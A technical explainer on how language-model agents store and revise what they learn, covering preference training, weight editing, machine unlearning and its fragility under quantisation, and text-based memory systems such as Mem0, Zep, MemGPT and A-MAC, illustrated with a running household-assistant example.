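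Tülu 3, whose full training recipe is public, used about one million worked examples, one million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 relied far more on verifiable rewards. Its developers trained a model on reasoning problems until it stopped improving, then had it generate many answers and kept the good ones. They used about 800,000 examples selected this way, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, for another round of supervised fine-tuning. They then finished training with a mixture of verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models. An agent can also store successful attempts in memory for later use, but DeepSeek's developers trained on them.

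In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models and combining their skills in a single model. The final model writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. According to Lambert, Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten each. Developers still differ widely in their methods, and those with the leading models don't publish full details.

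Written principles can replace some human judgments. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against a list of principles, and its choices help train the reward model. Other developers write a rubric, or scoring guide, for each prompt. Reading the principles doesn't show how well the trained model follows them.

### What replaces storing, weighting and retrieving

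Training begins with stored records. Christiano and colleagues kept a database of each pair of clips and the contractor's choice, but it was part of the training process, and the finished agent had no access to it. The agent retains a large set of numbers that all the examples have adjusted together.

The reward serves as an importance score. In one common method, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The strength of this effect depends on the difference between an answer's reward and the average. Suppose one of four attempts at a problem passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the difference is 0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for each failure. If all four pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, however much the problem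 matters to people. Unlike a generative agent's importance rating, the difference depends on how an answer compares with the alternatives.

Lessons stored in the weights don't have to be retrieved. The weights help produce every answer, so a failed search can't leave a lesson out, as it could leave out the peanut allergy in the dinner example. But a lesson can affect answers where it doesn't belong. Corrections also usually take a long time to have an effect, because they can't change the weights until the developer's next training run.

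Some experimental models change part of their weights during use. Zhoubian and colleagues classify this as online memory, and memory that stays fixed once training ends as offline memory. RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues used it produces offline memory. An example of online memory is Titans, which updates a small network inside the model as it reads. The survey lists drift, instability and a mismatch between the training objective and the real goal among the risks of such updates.

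### Why a single example is hard to remove

Deleting a comparison from the training database affects only future training. The model's weights contain no separate part for that comparison. Each update started from the weights left by earlier updates and changed many of the same numbers, so without the comparison, every later update would have been slightly different. For the same reason, nobody can trace an answer back through the weights to the examples behind it the way a developer can follow the pointers from a generative agent's reflection. The sure way to remove an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model.

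Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edited models give the new answer, give it when the question is reworded, leave unrelated answers unchanged, and use the new fact in further reasoning. The paper also tested SCR, which keeps the new facts as text and retrieves them. The table shows average scores out of 100 for a small reasoning model.

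| Method | Single edits | Successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| ROME (changes weights) | 24.75 | 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit (changes weights) | 22.35 | 24.16 |
| SCR (retrieves text) | 56.59 | 60.19 |

Successive edits with ROME destroyed the model, and most other weight-editing methods did no better. AlphaEdit kept working, but its edits were shallow. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 69 for giving the new answers but only 9 for using the new facts in further reasoning. An edited reasoning model also sometimes went back to the outdated fact while working through a problem.

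Ren and colleagues propose an explanation. A model's internal signals vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. The relative size of an edit's side effect along direction *k* is

*R*ₖ = √*n* |*c*ₖ| / σₖ

where *c*ₖ is the disturbance that the edit causes, and σₖ/√*n* is the usual size of the signal, measured over *n* inputs. (This σ is unrelated to the function in the reward model.) In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest signal was more than 100 million times as large as the weakest. A disturbance that is trivial beside a strong signal can overwhelm a weak one, and repeated edits add to the damage. The researchers call this a falsifiable hypothesis, and they don't rule out editing under carefully controlled conditions. AlphaEdit, for instance, left the model's accuracy in mathematics nearly unchanged after 100 edits.

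RoSE, a newer method presented in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), outperformed AlphaEdit over short series of edits. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its overall score for following instructions fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, and a busy user could easily correct an assistant 40 times in a month. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) instead describes LightEdit, which retrieves the knowledge needed for each query and requires little training.

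### Whether unlearning lasts

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without harming the rest. Many methods appear to work until someone quantises the model's weights, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values (16 in 4-bit quantisation). Developers often do this to save memory.

According to *QUAIL* (2026), standard unlearning methods change a model's weights very little, and the rounding done in compression often removes changes smaller than half a rounding step. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. In some of the paper's experiments, more than 80% of the removed knowledge came back.

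In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Some models passed checks at 16-bit precision but produced the forgotten content again when rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm. No method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) has since reported some progress with a method called MASC. It tests the method on MUSE, a benchmark that measures whether a model can still repeat or answer questions about text it should have forgotten. After 4-bit rounding, recall of the book excerpts did not increase. The method resisted rounding only partly on news articles, where the score for repeating text rose by 4.69 points to 5.79 and the score for answering questions rose by 9.43 points to 28.80.

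Rounding is only one way to recover removed knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, includes two further tests. One trains the model on related material and checks whether the forgotten answers return. The other checks the model's internal activity for traces of the answers. A model can pass an ordinary question-and-answer test and still fail either of these.

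*FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attack in which someone sends many deletion requests in a short time, and the repeated updates damage the model far beyond the material to be forgotten. A service that has to delete personal data by law would therefore do better to keep that data out of the weights.

### One correction in three systems

Suppose a user tells an assistant "never share my address" while arranging a delivery. A basic RAG system has no step for recording this instruction, so the next conversation starts without it. A developer could add it to the document collection, where it would be easy to read, change and delete, but the system might not retrieve it when the user later asks to be registered for a conference.

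A generative agent automatically records an instruction not to share an address, but it may give the instruction a low importance rating and fail to retrieve it later. The agent may also infer that the user values privacy and store this as a reflection. If the user later allows couriers to have the address, the old entry stays in the memory stream beside the new one. Deleting the original instruction leaves the reflection in place unless the program follows the pointers between them and deletes the reflection too.

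The instruction reaches the model's weights only if the developer trains on the conversation. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of their training prompts and did not use data from customers' live applications, so their process would probably have excluded it. If another developer turned the conversation into a comparison in which asking for permission is preferred to disclosing the address, that single comparison would have little effect. Thousands of similar ones would make the model more careful about addresses for everybody, including users who want the assistant to fill in delivery forms without asking. If the training examples contained the real address, the model might also memorise it.

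A developer could give each user a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leave the main model unchanged. Hu and colleagues note that developers can add, remove or replace adapters without disturbing what the main model learned in training. Removing a user's adapter would delete the lesson about the address, along with everything else the adapter had learned about that user.

| | RAG | Generative agent | Reinforcement-based alignment |
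|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Passages and their embeddings | Observations, reflections and plans, with times and ratings | Changes to the model's weights |
| Who writes it | The documents' authors, and whoever selects the documents | The agent, as it acts | The developer, using comparisons, principles or automatic checks |
| What gives it weight | Its match with the query | Recency, importance and relevance | Its reward compared with other answers, and the number of similar examples |
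| How it is recalled | A search for relevant passages | A search of the memory stream | No search; the weights affect every answer |
| How to correct it | Replace the passage | Add a new entry or revise the old one | Train again, or edit the weights and risk side effects |
| How to delete it | Remove the passage and its embedding | Remove the entry and the reflections based on it | Retrain without it; unlearning may not last |
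| How to inspect it | Read the passage | Read the entry and follow its pointers | Test the model's behaviour or examine its internal activity |

### Which layer should hold which lesson

Most deployed agents combine these approaches, so the practical choice is where to put each lesson. An agent built on a commercial model already has the results of preference training in its weights, and its developer may add document search and a log of past work. The layers also depend on one another. A retrieved instruction affects the model only because training made it likely to follow instructions, and some developers now use reinforcement learning to train the memory operations themselves.

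A common rule of thumb is to keep rules in the weights and facts in a store. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend weights for behavioural norms and general skills, and text for information that needs frequent updates or a traceable source. A rule such as "Ask before disclosing personal details" suits the weights because it applies to nearly every user and has to work even when the agent doesn't search the store. A product's price is better kept as text because it changes often and someone may need to check where the figure came from. The results on editing also support keeping new facts as text.

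But the rule of thumb fails in several common cases. "Never share my address" is a rule, but it applies to one user, who may change it tomorrow. A shop's refund policy is also a rule, and its staff need to be able to replace it in an afternoon. Both should be kept as text and added to the prompt by a more dependable method than similarity search, such as a short user profile or set of instructions that the program includes in every call.

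Some facts are also better kept in the weights than in a memory store. An agent that had to look up the meaning of every word or the syntax of a programming language would be too slow to be useful. Hu and colleagues themselves consider weights suitable for large bodies of specialist knowledge. Such knowledge changes slowly and is useful in many tasks, and few people will ask a developer to delete it.

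Some rules must hold every time, and neither layer can guarantee that. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the assistant still disclosed the address 1% of the time, or about 100 times in 10,000 forms. Putting the rule in the prompt may reduce that number, but the model can still fail to follow it. A safer design has an ordinary program check outgoing messages for the address and block any that contains it unless the user has given permission. The program needs the exact address and the current permission, so both must be kept in a store.

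Storing lessons as text first usually makes sense because mistakes there are easy to correct. A developer can move a lesson into the weights later if it has stayed the same for a long time and applies to most users. Faster answers can also justify the move. Ren and colleagues found that changing weights took longer for each edit but added no time to answering a question, whereas retrieval made updates quick and answers slower.

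## Deciding what to write down and in what form

A builder who stores an agent's experience as text has to decide what to save and in what form. The form determines how much work each write takes and what a later search can find.

Suppose that on Tuesday 3 March a user called Maya tells a household assistant that she lives in Leeds and is vegetarian. Her sister Ana, who can't eat shellfish, is staying until Sunday. Maya asks for a table for two on Friday and tells the assistant never to pay a deposit without asking her. The assistant replies that it has booked the Olive Tree for 7 pm. On 20 May, Maya mentions that she moved to York on 12 May.

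### Logs and summaries

A raw log keeps both conversations word for word, usually with an embedding for each exchange. Because it keeps outdated statements alongside current ones, a search for Maya's address can return Leeds, York or both.

A session summary might read "Maya, a vegetarian in Leeds, asked for a restaurant booking for herself and her sister." This is short and gives the topic, but it leaves out the shellfish and the rule about deposits. Many systems later summarise their summaries, and each pass drops a few more rare details, which Du calls summarization drift. If each pass kept a given detail 80% of the time, the detail would survive three passes only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In Du's example, an agent with 50 interactions a day summarises its history at least three times in a week.

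The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Agent memory* warns that a wrong conclusion can remain in a summary after the supporting material has left the model's context. The model may then lack the evidence to correct it. Du recommends keeping the raw records in an external store alongside any summary.

### Separate facts

Other systems break a conversation into atomic facts, short statements that make sense on their own, such as "Maya is vegetarian" and "Ana can't eat shellfish". Mem0, a memory service with an open-source version, is a well-known example. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes its original design. A language model read each pair of messages, along with the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation, and listed the facts worth keeping. The program then retrieved the ten existing memories most similar to each fact, and the model chose whether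 to add the fact, update an old memory, delete one or change nothing. When Maya moved, the model would probably have overwritten or deleted the entry about Leeds.

Mem0 dropped this design in April 2026. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and deletions sometimes removed things that mattered later. The new version only adds facts. It would keep both of Maya's addresses, so the assistant could understand a reference to her old neighbourhood, but retrieval has to identify which address is current.

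The old version also tended to ignore what the agent said, so it might never have recorded the booking at the Olive Tree. Mem0 reports that its score on questions about the assistant's own statements rose from 46.4 to 98.2 after the change. That figure comes from the company's test of its paid platform, which has features the open-source version lacks.

LangMem, a library from the software company LangChain, can store memories as a collection of facts or as a single profile. An example in LangChain's *How to Extract Semantic Memories* stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Maya", "lives in" and "Leeds", with an optional note on context. The profile in LangChain's *How to Manage User Profiles* is one structured record with details such as name, language and time zone. A profile is short enough to include in every prompt and easy to show to the user. However, a profile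 with one field for a home address can hold Leeds or York but not both, and it can't hold the rule about deposits unless the developer provided a field for it.

A fact taken out of its conversation can look more permanent than it was. AAIF gives the example of a user choosing Python for one prototype, which doesn't establish a lasting preference. A model might extract "Maya likes the Olive Tree" from Maya's conversation, although the assistant chose the restaurant.

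### Linked notes and graphs

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores experience as linked notes, based on a card-index method called Zettelkasten. Each note contains the original text and its time, along with keywords, tags and a description written by a language model. The system finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings, and the model selects which to link to the new one. The model can also rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of those older notes. After Maya's move, for instance, it might change the description of the March note from "Maya's home and diet" to "Maya's diet and former home".

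The note keeps the original words but loses the earlier description. A poor description also makes the note harder to find, because the note's embedding covers both the description and the original text. Keeping the original text measurably helps. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MEM and the older Mem0 on questions about what an assistant had said in a single session. A-MEM answered at least 98% correctly with either of two models, while Mem0 answered 50% and 55% correctly.

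Zep stores facts in a graph, where people, places and things are nodes and the relationships between them are edges. In an example from its documentation, "Kendra loves Adidas shoes" becomes two nodes joined by the edge "loves". Zep also keeps every raw message and links each fact to the message it came from (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). It uses the message's date to interpret relative times, so "until Sunday" becomes a date such as 8 March.

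For each fact, Zep records when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system learned it, and when the system marked it as out of date.

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya lives in Leeds | Unknown | 12 May | 3 March | 20 May |
| Maya lives in York | 12 May | – | 20 May | – |

If the assistant sent a parcel to Leeds on 15 May, these times explain the mistake, because they show that Maya had already moved but the system didn't record the move until 20 May. With only one date per fact, a developer couldn't tell whether the assistant lacked the information or failed to use it.

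The accuracy of the times depends on the model that assigns them. Zep uses a language model to check whether a new fact contradicts an old one and, if so, sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, always gives priority to newer information, so a joke about living at the office could put an end date on the entry for York. AAIF also cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti could overwrite details stored on a node, such as a person's attributes, even though it kept the history of relationships.

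### Memory that the agent edits itself

MemGPT, now developed under the name Letta, lets the agent write its own memories, whereas the designs above use a separate process to turn conversations into memories. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) modelled it on operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast, limited memory and its disk. MemGPT's prompt contains fixed instructions, a small block of text that the agent can edit, and a queue of recent messages. A database of all past messages and an archive for longer texts are kept outside the prompt. The agent edits the block and searches or adds to the outside stores through function calls, which are structured commands that a program carries out.

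With Maya, the agent might write "Vegetarian. Lives in Leeds. Ask before paying deposits" in the editable block and leave Ana's shellfish restriction in the queue. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the program warns the agent to save anything important. When the window is full, the program replaces messages filling up to half of it with a summary. The removed messages stay in the database, but the agent must search for them. If it didn't save Ana's restriction, on her next visit it would have to decide to search before suggesting a seafood restaurant. The rule about deposits is safer because the editable block appears in every prompt.

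A plain text file is the simplest version of this design. The agent could keep a file on Maya, change "Leeds" to "York" in May and add a line about Ana. Maya or a developer can open the file and correct it, and version control can preserve each earlier draft. But according to AAIF, files tend to accumulate old decisions, duplicates and guesses, so the contents become harder to trust even though anyone can read them.

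### What a write costs

| Form | Model calls per write | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | None, only an embedding | No text, but outdated statements look current |
| Session summary | One per summary | Rare details and exact wording |
| Facts (Mem0, 2025) | One to extract facts, then a decision on each | Context, overwritten facts and much of what the agent said |
| Facts (Mem0, since April 2026) | One | Context |
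| Linked notes (A-MEM) | Two | Earlier descriptions of a note |
| Graph (Zep) | Several, to find and match entities and compare facts | Details that don't become nodes or edges, unless the agent rereads the message |
| Tiers (MemGPT) | Part of the agent's own calls, plus a summary when the window is full | Immediate access to removed messages |
| Plain files | Part of the agent's own calls | Earlier wording, unless someone keeps versions |

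The count for A-MEM comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which examined the released code. The A-MEM paper describes three stages, but the code handles linking and rewriting in a single call.

These calls add up because most of them happen whether or not anyone asks about the stored information. Dai and colleagues measured token use on LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of long conversations with questions about them. With GPT-4.1-mini as the model, the older Mem0 used about 1.52 million tokens to build its memory of one conversation, and A-MEM used 1.46 million. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt took about 31,500 tokens per question, compared with 2,100 for Mem0, so Mem0 would need about 52 questions per conversation before it saved any tokens overall. This calculation ignores differences in price between input and output tokens, but an assistant that rarely needs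 its old conversations could easily spend more on writing memories than it saves on reading them.

LangChain's *Background Quickstart Guide* distinguishes between notes that the agent saves during the conversation and memories that a separate process extracts in the background. Background writing doesn't delay the reply, but a new fact may not be available for the next message. That would be a problem if Maya stated her rule about deposits and then immediately asked for a booking.

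### What summaries omit

Dai and colleagues designed RecMem to make fewer model calls by waiting for a topic to recur. At first, it only stores each exchange with an embedding. When a new exchange closely resembles at least five earlier ones (four in longer, task-based conversations), a model writes a summary of the group. A further step compares the summary with the original exchanges and stores any details missing from the summary as separate facts. On LoCoMo, RecMem used about 193,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory, roughly an eighth of what Mem0 used.

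Because RecMem has three layers, the researchers could remove one at a time and see which questions the system could no longer answer. Another language model judged the answers.

| Version of RecMem | Score on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| All three layers | 81.10 |
| Without summaries | 79.94 |
| Without facts | 70.58 |
| Without the raw log | 51.88 |

Removing the facts lowered the score by more than ten points, even though the summaries and the raw log were still there. The questions evidently depended on details that the summaries had dropped and that searching the log didn't reliably find. Removing the summaries lowered the score only slightly because the facts already contained most of the information needed to answer the questions.

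The summaries still helped RecMem write its memory. When the model extracted facts directly from the conversation, without a summary to check against, the score fell from 79.94 to 74.22. A summary seems to help the model notice what is missing, even if the agent never reads it when answering.

The large drop without the raw log is partly due to RecMem's design. Exchanges that never recur exist only in the log, so removing it deletes them. A system that extracted facts from every exchange would probably lose less. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one model, and the benchmark's questions test recall of small details more than general understanding of the conversation.

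RecMem is built on the assumption that important things come up repeatedly. The RecMem paper acknowledges that this can miss a safety instruction or a user's restriction that comes up only once. Maya's rule about deposits came up only once, so it would remain in the log, where a search might find it, but RecMem wouldn't turn it into a separate fact.

### Choosing what to admit

Storing everything can make an agent worse, although it avoids difficult choices when memories are written. Luo and colleagues cite research in which unrestricted memory growth harmed agents because stored errors spread to later work. LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications* describes the trade-off between eager and selective writing in terms of precision, the share of stored entries that are worth having, and recall, the share of worthwhile information that is stored.

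AAIF recommends storing stable preferences, lasting project constraints, important decisions and verified facts. It advises against storing passing errors, raw tool output, speculation, secrets and untrusted content. Most systems rely on the model's instructions to guide these decisions, but a few train the model to make them. Du describes Agentic Memory, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to store, summarise or discard information. The model learned to summarise before its context window filled up, but training it was expensive.

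Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, propose a method called A-MAC that makes the decision explicit. It gives each candidate memory *m* five scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

*S*(*m*) = *w*₁*U* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*N* + *w*₄*R* + *w*₅*T*

None of the weights is negative, and together they add up to 1. A-MAC stores the candidate if *S* reaches a threshold.

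- **Utility (*U*)** is a language model's estimate of how likely the information is to help in future conversations.
- **Confidence (*C*)** measures how well the conversation supports the candidate. It uses ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.
- **Novelty (*N*)** is 1 minus the candidate's highest cosine similarity to any existing memory.
- **Recency (*R*)** is e^(−0.01τ), where τ is the number of hours since someone mentioned the information. It halves about every 69 hours.
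- **Content type (*T*)** comes from rules that recognise kinds of statement. Preferences and facts about identity score high, and temporary states score low.

To set the weights, the researchers used conversations in which each candidate already had a label saying whether to store it. They tried many combinations of weights and thresholds on five different splits of the data, and kept the combination with the best average F1. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *Q* into one number:

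F1 = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*)

It is high only when both are high. The best threshold was 0.55.

The next table applies this threshold to three candidates from Maya's first conversation, using invented scores. The last two columns compare equal weights with weights that favour content type (0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.4, in the order of the formula).

| Candidate | *U* | *C* | *N* | *R* | *T* | Equal weights | Type-heavy weights |
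|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya is vegetarian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ana is staying until Sunday | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Maya prefers window seats | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, A-MAC would store all three candidates. With the type-heavy weights, it would reject the news of Ana's visit, which will be useless after Sunday, but store the claim about window seats, which Maya never mentioned. Because the formula adds the scores, a false statement that sounds like a useful preference can score high enough to be stored despite its lack of evidence. To guard against invented memories, a builder could reject any candidate below a minimum confidence before calculating the total.

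The separate scores have weaknesses too. A dangerous mistake could receive a high confidence score, since "Ana can eat shellfish" shares most of its words with "Ana can't eat shellfish". An important correction such as "Maya lives in York" could receive a low novelty score because it closely resembles the old entry about Leeds. If the correction passes the threshold anyway, A-MAC's step for conflicting memories keeps the higher-scoring version and merges the two.

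### What A-MAC's results show

Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on 225 candidates that they had not used to set the weights.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random admission | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| MemGPT | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| Equal weights | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 |
| A-MEM | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 |
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 |

A-MAC had the best F1, but its precision was only 0.417, so more than half of the memories it stored were labelled not worth storing. Its F1 lead over A-MEM is also small. The simplest counts that fit these figures are 35 good memories out of 84 stored for A-MAC and 36 out of 97 for A-MEM. On those counts, A-MAC would have kept out 12 more unwanted memories than A-MEM and missed one good one. A-MEM's perfect recall isn't surprising, since Xu and colleagues designed it to organise new memories and gave it no step for rejecting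 them. The researchers represented MemGPT by a formula based on recency and importance, but the real system lets the agent decide what to save, so its low score is weak evidence of how MemGPT performs in use.

Storing nearly everything also scores well on this test. On the data used to choose the threshold, the loosest settings had perfect recall and an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.571 for the best setting.

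The researchers then removed one score at a time. Removing content type lowered F1 the most, by 0.107, to 0.476. Removing novelty lowered it by 0.028, utility by 0.023, confidence by 0.015 and recency by 0.013. Recency may have mattered least because most candidates are recent when a system first considers storing them.

The model call that estimates utility took 2,580 of the 2,644 milliseconds that A-MAC needed for each candidate. Without that call, F1 was 0.560, still higher than A-MEM's, and the remaining scores took about 64 milliseconds. For a busy system, a few simple rules about content could be a better choice than asking a model to predict what will be useful.

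The evidence isn't strong enough to settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they made the labels. If the labellers thought preferences were worth storing and passing moods weren't, a rule that makes the same distinction would naturally do well. Zhang and colleagues also describe LoCoMo as 30 conversations that include technical support and research, while Chhikara and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both describe it as ten conversations about everyday life.

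A-MAC's F1 scores for different subjects also conflict with its overall score. It scored 0.482 on 127 candidates from personal conversations and 0.338 on 98 from professional ones. These groups make up the full 225, yet the overall score is 0.583. This can't happen if all three scores describe the same decisions, because the F1 of a combined set always lies between the scores of its parts. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

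The test also covers only the decision to store, so it doesn't show whether an agent with A-MAC's memories answers questions better or makes fewer mistakes. The rules for content type suit conversations in which people state their preferences openly, and a coding agent's log of commands and error messages would need different rules. A builder can still use A-MAC's approach by labelling a few hundred candidate memories from the agent's own work and checking which scores predict whether a memory later proves useful.

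### Memory features from OpenAI and Anthropic

Commercial products combine several of these forms. According to AAIF, OpenAI's Conversations API keeps a lasting record of messages, tool calls and results that an application can reopen in another session or on another device. This record is a raw log, so it too can hold both an old preference and the one that replaced it.

Anthropic offers developers a beta feature that replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Its coding agent, Claude Code, uses files instead. People write lasting instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, while Claude adds its own notes about patterns, corrections and preferences through a feature called auto memory. Users can read and edit both. AAIF recommends keeping them clearly separate, because a guess the agent wrote down during one task shouldn't have the same authority as a rule the project's maintainers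 approved.

Anthropic also provides a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a directory. The developer's application controls where those files are stored, so users can see, correct or delete them only if the developer has built a way to do so.

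## Revising importance scores from outcomes

Suppose Maya's assistant stores the entry "The Olive Tree is good for small groups" and rates its importance at 7, which is a guess about how useful the entry will be. If the restaurant changes hands in June and the next five bookings go badly, a generative agent of the original design keeps the rating at 7. Many agents already log the results that could correct the guess. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, argues that most memory systems discard this evidence and proposes a simple way to use it.

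### What importance scores contribute

One test of whether importance scores help comes from Shinde (2026), in *SCM*, which describes an experimental memory for chat assistants. SCM gives each entry this score:

importance = 0.30 × novelty + 0.20 × |emotion| + 0.35 × task relevance + 0.15 × repetition

Like A-MAC, SCM measures novelty by how little an entry resembles what is already stored. A language model estimates emotion, and SCM takes the absolute value, so strong negative feeling counts as much as strong positive feeling. Task relevance is the entry's similarity to the conversation's current goal. Repetition rises as the system uses the entry, whether or not the entry helped. During periodic maintenance, SCM strengthens links between important entries and deletes entries with low scores.

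Shinde told the system 22 facts over ten turns of conversation, then asked about them.

| Configuration | Facts recalled, out of 22 | Entries in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCM | 22 | 24 |
| All entries equally important | 18 | 55 |
| No forgetting | 22 | 72 |
| Plain similarity search | 19 | 55 |

SCM recalled four fewer facts when it treated all entries as equally important. But plain similarity search, which uses no importance score, recalled one more fact than that weakened version. The result is therefore clearer evidence that SCM depends on its score than that memory systems in general need one. The test was also very easy, with statements such as "I live in Mumbai", and Shinde chose the four weights using the same set of tests. The paper also mistakenly says that the threshold for deleting entries rises as the store grows, but the printed formula makes it fall.

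All five runs of each test gave identical results, which Shinde attributes to fixed random seeds and plainly worded facts. Shinde expects more variation with different phrasing. The language model also supplies only one of the four parts of the score, so identical results may not mean that its ratings are consistent. These tests don't establish whether a model would give the same rating to a reworded account of the same event.

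Another design, described by Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian (2026), in *AgentIR*, adds importance to the result of two searches, one for matching words and one for similar meaning:

score = 1/(60 + rank₁) + 1/(60 + rank₂) + α e^(−age/τ) + β*w*

The ranks are the entry's positions in the two searches, *w* is its importance between 0 and 1, and α and β set the size of the bonuses for recency and importance. Yuan and colleagues intend the recency bonus to break ties without overriding a strong match. They set α to 0.005, compared with a maximum of about 0.033 from the two searches together.

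A bonus this small can still do more than break ties, because neighbouring ranks have very similar scores. An old entry that comes first in both searches scores 2/61, or 0.0328. A brand-new entry that comes eleventh in both scores 2/71 + 0.005, or 0.0332, so it ranks higher. An importance bonus of the same size would have the same effect. The formula that Yuan and colleagues tested on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, leaves out the importance term, so those results can't show whether importance helps.

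### Two counters for each entry

Simsek's measure, Memory Worth, replaces the guess with a record of results. Each entry has two counters, *S* for success and *F* for failure. Whenever the agent retrieves the entry for a task, the system adds to one of them according to how the task turns out. The entry's worth is its share of successes:

worth = *S* / (*S* + *F*)

An entry the agent has never retrieved gets 0.5. If the agent retrieves several entries together, they share one point, either equally or in proportion to a score such as relevance. The examples below use whole points to keep the arithmetic simple. A-MAC scores entries before the agent has used them, to decide which to admit, so a builder could use both methods.

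The system needs both counters because the ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. An entry with 80 successes and 20 failures has the same worth, 0.80, as one with 8 successes and 2 failures. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the ratio is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), where *n* is the number of outcomes. That is 0.04 for the first entry and 0.13 for the second. Two more failures would lower the first entry's worth to 0.78 and the second's to 0.67.

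A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every entry. The two entries then score 0.79 and 0.75, and the corrected scores approach the plain ratio as evidence builds up. Simsek instead withholds judgement until the agent has retrieved an entry at least ten times. After that, a worth above 0.60 counts as high, one below 0.40 counts as low, and anything in between counts as mixed. An entry about a peanut allergy that has been retrieved only twice would be "uncertain", which isn't a reason to delete it.

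Long records also make the score slow to change. Suppose both entries become false and every later task that uses them fails. The entry with 8 successes falls below 0.40 after 11 more failures, while the entry with 80 successes takes 101. A system could give recent results more weight, but Simsek's mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

### What the convergence result says

Simsek proves that an entry's worth converges to the probability that a task succeeds when the agent retrieves that entry. The proof assumes that the relationship between retrieval and success stays the same over time, and that the entry always has some minimum chance of retrieval. It also assumes that every task clearly succeeds or fails, and that no retrieved entry's share of the credit shrinks towards zero. Finally, it assumes that the chance of success when the agent retrieves the entry does not depend on what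 happened in earlier tasks.

Simsek also assumes that whether an entry is retrieved is independent of the task's outcome, given the history so far. Taken literally, this would make the measure useless, because every entry would converge to the same worth. The convergence result doesn't need the assumption in that form, because the main step of the proof relies on the constant chance of success instead.

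The result doesn't establish how many retrievals are enough, and it concerns association, not cause. An entry can have a high worth because it helps, or because the agent retrieves it for easy tasks or alongside entries that help.

### How well the score tracks usefulness

In the most favourable simulation, Simsek gave each of 100 entries a true usefulness between 0 and 1. Each task used eight random entries, and its chance of success was their average usefulness plus some noise. Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely the ranking of entries by worth matched their ranking by true usefulness. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

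| Tasks completed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |

A personal assistant that handled ten tasks every day would take nearly three years to reach ten thousand, and by then many of the facts would have changed.

The order of the scores is more informative than their absolute values, because eight entries share responsibility for each outcome. A perfectly useful entry would normally appear with seven others of average usefulness, so its worth would settle at about (1 + 7 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.56. A completely useless entry would settle at about 0.44. In the long run, neither would cross the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40, except by chance or in an unusual collection.

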